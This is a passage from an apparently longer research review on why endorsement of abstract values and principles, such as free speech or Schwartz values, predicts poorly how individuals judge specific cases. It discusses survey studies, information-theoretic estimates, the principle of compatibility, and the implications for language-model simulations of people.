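It is debatable whether these voters were inconsistent. Prothro and Grigg concede that people interpreted the statements differently, and that someone who would silence a Communist is probably reacting to communism, not to free speech. Femia (1979), in *Elites, Participation, and the Democratic Creed*, disputes the study's theoretical and empirical soundness. The dispute matters less for prediction, because a model given only a voter's endorsement of equal influence can't predict which side of the referendum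 question they are on, whatever their reasons. Education would have been a better predictor, because more educated voters gave more democratic answers to all ten applications, even though they agreed with the principles about as much as other voters did.

When nearly everyone endorses a principle, knowing whether a person endorses it can only slightly improve predictions of their verdict on a case. Suppose that 95 out of 100 people endorse a principle, and that the 100 verdicts on a case split evenly between "allow" and "forbid". The principle is most predictive if the five people who reject it all give the same verdict, for example "forbid". The 95 endorsers then include 45 who say "forbid" and 50 who say "allow". Predicting "forbid" for the five and "allow" for everyone else is right 55 times out of 100, compared with 50 for a guess that ignores the principle.

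The gain is just as small when measured as information. An evenly split yes/no verdict has 1 bit of uncertainty. Once we know who endorses the principle, no uncertainty remains for the five rejecters, but 0.998 bits remain for the endorsers, who split 50 to 45. The average is 0.95 × 0.998, or about 0.95 bits, so the principle provides about 0.05 bits. That is 0.036 nats, the unit Sorensen and colleagues use, and less than half of what raters' past verdicts provided in the hate speech data. Even this gain assumes that rejecting the principle perfectly predicts the verdict. In general, knowing whether someone endorses a principle can't raise accuracy by more than the share of people who reject it.

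Later surveys also found near-unanimity on abstract principles but division on more specific questions. According to the lecture slides *Measurement and Theory of Democratic Attitudes*, McClosky found in 1964 that both politically influential people and the general public overwhelmingly supported abstract principles, but that the public had no consensus on the rules of the game. The Business Standard's *People want free speech* reports that 94% of people across 33 countries thought it important to be able to speak without censorship. The Future of Free Speech (2025) ran a new round of that survey in October 2024 and again found high support in the abstract in most countries, but lower and more divided support for allowing statements that offend minorities or insult the flag. Techdirt reports that only 47% of Americans aged 18 to 34 would allow speech that offends minority groups, compared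 with 70% of those over 55.

A gap between these averages does not by itself show poor prediction. If everyone's support fell by the same amount from principle to practice, the general answer would still predict the specific one perfectly. Gurbisz, Potoczek and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Linking Equality‐Based Respect Norms with General and Specific Tolerance*, asked 300 Poles about tolerance of Jews, first in principle and then for prayer rooms at work, religious education in schools and a day off on Yom Kippur. Average support fell from 5.38 to 4.28 on a 7-point scale, but the two scores correlated at 0.68 across participants. Their general scores varied a good deal, whereas the American voters who simply answered "agree" all gave the same general answer.

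Finer scales therefore help if people's ratings vary. They were not enough in Chen and colleagues' chatbot study, where participants rated nearly everything as important and the ratings did not detectably improve predictions.

### Verdicts that nearly everyone shares

When most people give the same verdict, a simulation can be highly accurate without capturing any differences between individuals. In September 2025, Goldberg, Owens and Woodworth asked 1,447 American adults whether some speech can be as damaging as physical violence, and whether violence is sometimes justified to stop a person from engaging in harmful public speech (*Americans' Troubling Views on Speech, Harm, and Violence*, 2025). On the second question, 76% disagreed, 11% agreed, and the rest were neutral or declined to answer.

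The general belief is clearly related to the verdict. Among people who thought that speech can be as damaging as violence, 14% said violence is sometimes justified, compared with 7% of those who disagreed. But the best prediction for a member of either group is that they won't endorse violence. That prediction is right for 89% of people, and knowing the belief doesn't improve its accuracy. The belief provides roughly 0.008 bits of information about the verdict. Even among liberals under 30, the group most accepting of violence that Goldberg and colleagues describe, only 31% said it is sometimes justified.

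Knowing that a small risk is doubled for some people can still help someone decide whom to question further, but it doesn't improve scores on a benchmark that counts correct predictions. The stroke scenarios had the same problem, since nearly every patient chose tPA over no treatment.

### Two endorsed values in conflict

Ipsos (2022) found that 92% of respondents in an American survey called freedom of speech extremely or very important to them. When Goldberg and colleagues asked whether free expression should sometimes give way to social harmony and inclusivity, 37% agreed, 43% disagreed and 20% did neither. The surveys had different participants, but they suggest why the first answer is a poor guide to the second. A person who calls free speech very important hasn't said how much of it they would give up for social harmony and inclusivity, which they may also consider very important.

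A political scientist interviewed in the Niskanen Center's *Why do Americans accept democratic backsliding* considers this a more common reason why people depart from democratic principles in practice than confusion about what the principles require.

Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) provide a more direct test in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* More than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore completed the same 21-item Schwartz questionnaire used in the everyday dilemmas. They then picked realistic questions they considered culturally revealing. For each question, they chose the values that mattered for answering it, ranked those values and wrote an answer. A language model mapped the chosen values onto Schwartz's ten values.

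For each pair of values that a participant ranked differently in a situation, the researchers checked whether the participant's questionnaire scores gave the same order. The orders matched about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for a random order. Scores from people with very different values matched less often, so the participant's own scores contained some signal, but hardly any of it carried over to particular situations. Some of the loss is probably measurement error from the model's translation and from a questionnaire with two or three items per value.

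Participants' priorities also changed with the topic. On law, rights and social justice, they gave more weight to conformity than to self-direction (0.201 compared with 0.153). On personal life choices, they gave self-direction about three times the weight of conformity (0.361 compared with 0.115), so no single ranking of the two values could fit both topics.

Yao and colleagues measured rankings of values rather than verdicts, and inferring verdicts from rankings adds another source of error. They had a language model judge whether each written answer fitted the participant's ranking of values. It judged that the answer fitted in 95.3% of cases, and in 84.5% after they swapped the top two values. Many answers are therefore compatible with either order. One participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted media companies held responsible for misinformation, the first for the sake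 of accuracy and the second to protect public safety and social order.

Researchers can measure the trade-offs that abstract answers leave out by making people choose. In *Democracy in America?*, Graham and Svolik (2018) had Americans choose between candidates, some of whom took positions that violate democratic principles, to find out what people would trade those principles for. The kidney studies used the same method to measure how people trade off patients' attributes.

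### Facts and the meaning of words

Suppose two people agree that speech should be free unless it does harm, but one counts humiliation as harm and the other counts only physical injury. A language model that knows only their shared principle can't predict that they will disagree about a speaker who mocks a religious minority.

Goldberg and colleagues give some support for the claim that people who hold the same principle about harm understand the word differently. After they adjusted for ideology, age and other characteristics, 42% of people who thought speech can be as damaging as violence favoured restricting expression for the sake of harmony, compared with 26% of people who did not. How a person understands harm is evidently informative, but because both figures are below 50%, the best prediction for anyone in either group is still that they would not favour restrictions. The researchers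 didn't ask whether respondents accepted a general principle about harm, so the claim remains an inference.

An unfamiliar word can also hide a value that a person holds. *LKValues* (2026) reports that, during the development of a survey of Sri Lankan values, many respondents rated "political freedom" as not very important, but support for the same idea was stronger when the question described a situation. The researchers suspect that people didn't recognise the term. A model that relied on the ratings would have underestimated support for freedom in particular cases, the opposite of the error it would make with the American voters.

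Different beliefs about facts, like different readings of a word, can lead people with the same values to different judgments. In the kidney interviews, some participants based their threshold for waiting time on the interviewer's figure for survival on dialysis. Given another figure, they might have chosen differently out of the same concern for the patient. The participants who refused the flu vaccine in the digital twin data may have doubted the stated risks, but this is a guess because nobody asked them.

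### Close calls

A person who is nearly indifferent between two options may choose differently if asked again. If she would choose one of them 60% of the time, the best possible prediction is right 60% of the time, even with a perfect account of her values.

The kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues found that choices were less stable when the person's own weights gave the two patients similar scores. We can only infer that abstract answers do especially badly on such cases, because none of the studies of stated values separated close calls from clear ones.

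When a person's values conflict, more of her choices can reveal how she weighs one value against another, even if she never said so, but they can't make her verdict predictable in a close call, where she is undecided. Without a retest, as in the adaptive stroke trial, the two kinds of case are hard to tell apart.

### Choices with a cost

Acting on a value such as generosity or caution can mean giving up money, time or other people's approval. Telling an interviewer that one holds the value requires no such sacrifice, so a general question about values doesn't measure how much a person would give up.

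Stated opinions can also make people look worse than their behavior does. In Tallahassee, 42.0% of the voters told Prothro and Grigg that a Black candidate should not be allowed to run for mayor. Yet a few months earlier, a Black candidate had actively campaigned for that office, and white residents had not tried to obstruct him. The researchers suggest that many people with undemocratic opinions are too apathetic to act on them.

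In the privacy game run by De Ninno and colleagues, players who described themselves as cautious took risks once there was something to gain, which is the more familiar direction of mismatch. Concern for reputation can also distort people's abstract answers. Some of the office workers studied by Shang and colleagues realised that they had described how they wished to appear.

These examples are suggestive, but none isolates the effect of having something to lose. In economic games in which a player divides money with someone else, a personal loss is part of the choice because a generous player keeps less. A cleaner test would give the same people the same case with and without a real personal loss, then check whether their stated values predicted one choice better than the other. Most case-level judgments in the simulation studies were hypothetical, so incentives probably explain little of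 the poor accuracy there. Incentives matter more for anyone using a simulation to predict conduct.

### The principle of compatibility

Social psychologists faced a similar problem decades ago, when they found that attitudes could predict behaviour poorly even when measured reliably. Armitage and Christian describe a 1937 study in which Corey used an established, reliable attitude scale and found a correlation of only 0.02 between attitudes and behaviour.

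In *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, Ajzen and Fishbein (1977) reviewed research on how attitudes relate to behavior and proposed an explanation now known as the principle of compatibility. Attitudes and acts each have four elements: an action, a target, a context and a time. The review found strong relations only when the attitude and the act matched in at least the action and the target. An attitude should therefore predict behavior that is as general or as specific as the attitude itself.

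The question "Do you support free speech?" doesn't specify who is speaking or in what form. In the General Social Survey, NORC asks about six kinds of speaker and three forms of expression. In 2018, Americans' answers varied with both. They were least tolerant of a Muslim clergyman who preaches hatred of the United States, followed by a racist. For four of the six speakers, tolerance was considerably lower when the question was whether the person should be allowed to teach in a college.

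Contraception is a simple example of how specific attitudes can predict specific behaviour. Macmillan's *Predicting Behavior* summarises a 1979 study by Davidson and Jaccard, which found that women's use of the Pill was unrelated to their general attitudes toward birth control but correlated with their attitudes toward taking the Pill.

In *Increasing Attitude-Behavior Correspondence by Broadening the Scope of the Behavioral Measure*, Weigel and Newman (1976) measured the environmental attitudes of 44 residents of a medium-sized town. Over the next eight months, they offered each resident various opportunities to help the environment. Attitudes correlated with single actions at 0.29 on average, and with an index of all the actions at 0.62. Both figures are uncertain because the sample was small, but one would expect the difference from statistical theory.

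Each act depends partly on the general attitude and partly on circumstances peculiar to it, such as the weather on the day of a litter collection. Averaging over many acts cancels much of the second part. If an attitude correlates with each single verdict at *r*, and verdicts on any two cases correlate with each other at *c*, its correlation with a person's average verdict over *k* equally variable cases is

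*r*√*k* / √(1 + (*k* − 1)*c*).

A questionnaire can predict fairly well how strict someone is overall but still predict poorly whether they will excuse the bedside lie. Suppose *r* is 0.2, about the average correlation in the mega-study of digital twins, and *c* is 0.1. Over 20 cases, the correlation rises to about 0.53. Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier for moral questionnaires, a researcher could then tell with about 68% accuracy whether a person is stricter than the typical participant over the whole set. For a single case on which people split evenly, accuracy would be about 56%.

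The average here is each person's own average over many cases, not the group average that twins often reproduce well.

The correlation of 0.68 that Gurbisz and colleagues found fits this principle, because it is between two averages of nine answers each, where a strong relation is expected. The Polis results can't confirm the principle, because the accuracy for single comments was calculated by assuming that errors cancel out in averages. None of the simulation studies appears to compare how well stated values predict a single verdict with how well they predict the same person's average across verdicts. The claim that stated values predict averages of case-level judgments better than single ones is therefore still mainly an inference from research on behaviour.

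How much averaging helps should also vary between topics. It helps most when people are consistently strict or lenient, as raters seem to be in the toxicity data studied by Sorensen and colleagues. In their hate speech data, raters seemed to differ more in what they objected to, so averages should be harder to predict there.

The part of the claim about specific answers has more direct support. Raters' politics helped to predict their political opinions but hardly helped to predict their verdicts on hateful comments. Requests for shorter chatbot answers were better evidence of the length people preferred than general importance ratings were. The small dilemma-training study also suggests that specific answers are more informative.

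But specific evidence is not always enough. In the study by Deng and colleagues, about 200 past verdicts per person added very little accuracy on new everyday dilemmas. The verdicts were all about concrete cases, but each case involved different people and acts. By Ajzen and Fishbein's standard, a verdict about a friend's birthday party may be no more compatible with a dilemma about a colleague's mistake than a general statement is.

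### Where abstract answers do help

Abstract answers are most useful when people disagree about a principle and their judgments of the case depend on whether they accept it. Suppose half of people accept a principle, 80% of them would allow some act, and 80% of the others would forbid it. Knowing whether a person accepts the principle raises the accuracy of predicting their judgment from 50% to 80%. It provides 0.28 bits of information about that judgment, more than five times the maximum in the example with 95% agreement.

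Religion and political ideology often sort issues in this way. Value statements helped GPT-4o most on the religious questions in the World Values Survey, and ideology was strong evidence of Americans' political opinions. One likely reason is that churches and parties teach positions on particular issues as well as general principles. A person who names their party may therefore reveal their position on abortion or gun control, so the model doesn't have to derive it from their values.

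Ideology helps predict a person's judgment on a political issue only if liberals and conservatives divide on that issue. When Goldberg and colleagues asked about restricting expression for the sake of harmony, 41% of liberals and 37% of conservatives agreed, so knowing someone's ideology barely helped predict their answer. Differences between men and women within each camp were larger. After adjustment for other characteristics, 45% of conservative women and 31% of conservative men favoured restrictions, compared with 35% of liberal women and 46% of liberal men.

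Sorting also does not help distinguish people on the same side, such as the members of one party whose answers Wang and colleagues' models predicted only weakly.

A general statement can also be enough to predict a person's judgment if the person treats one value as decisive, as each artificial "rater" in ValuePrism did. A patient who sincerely believes that withdrawing life support is always a sin comes close to this. A model can predict her choice without knowing how she weighs her values against each other, unless she has begun to doubt the rule, as Alice had in Marchegiani's example.
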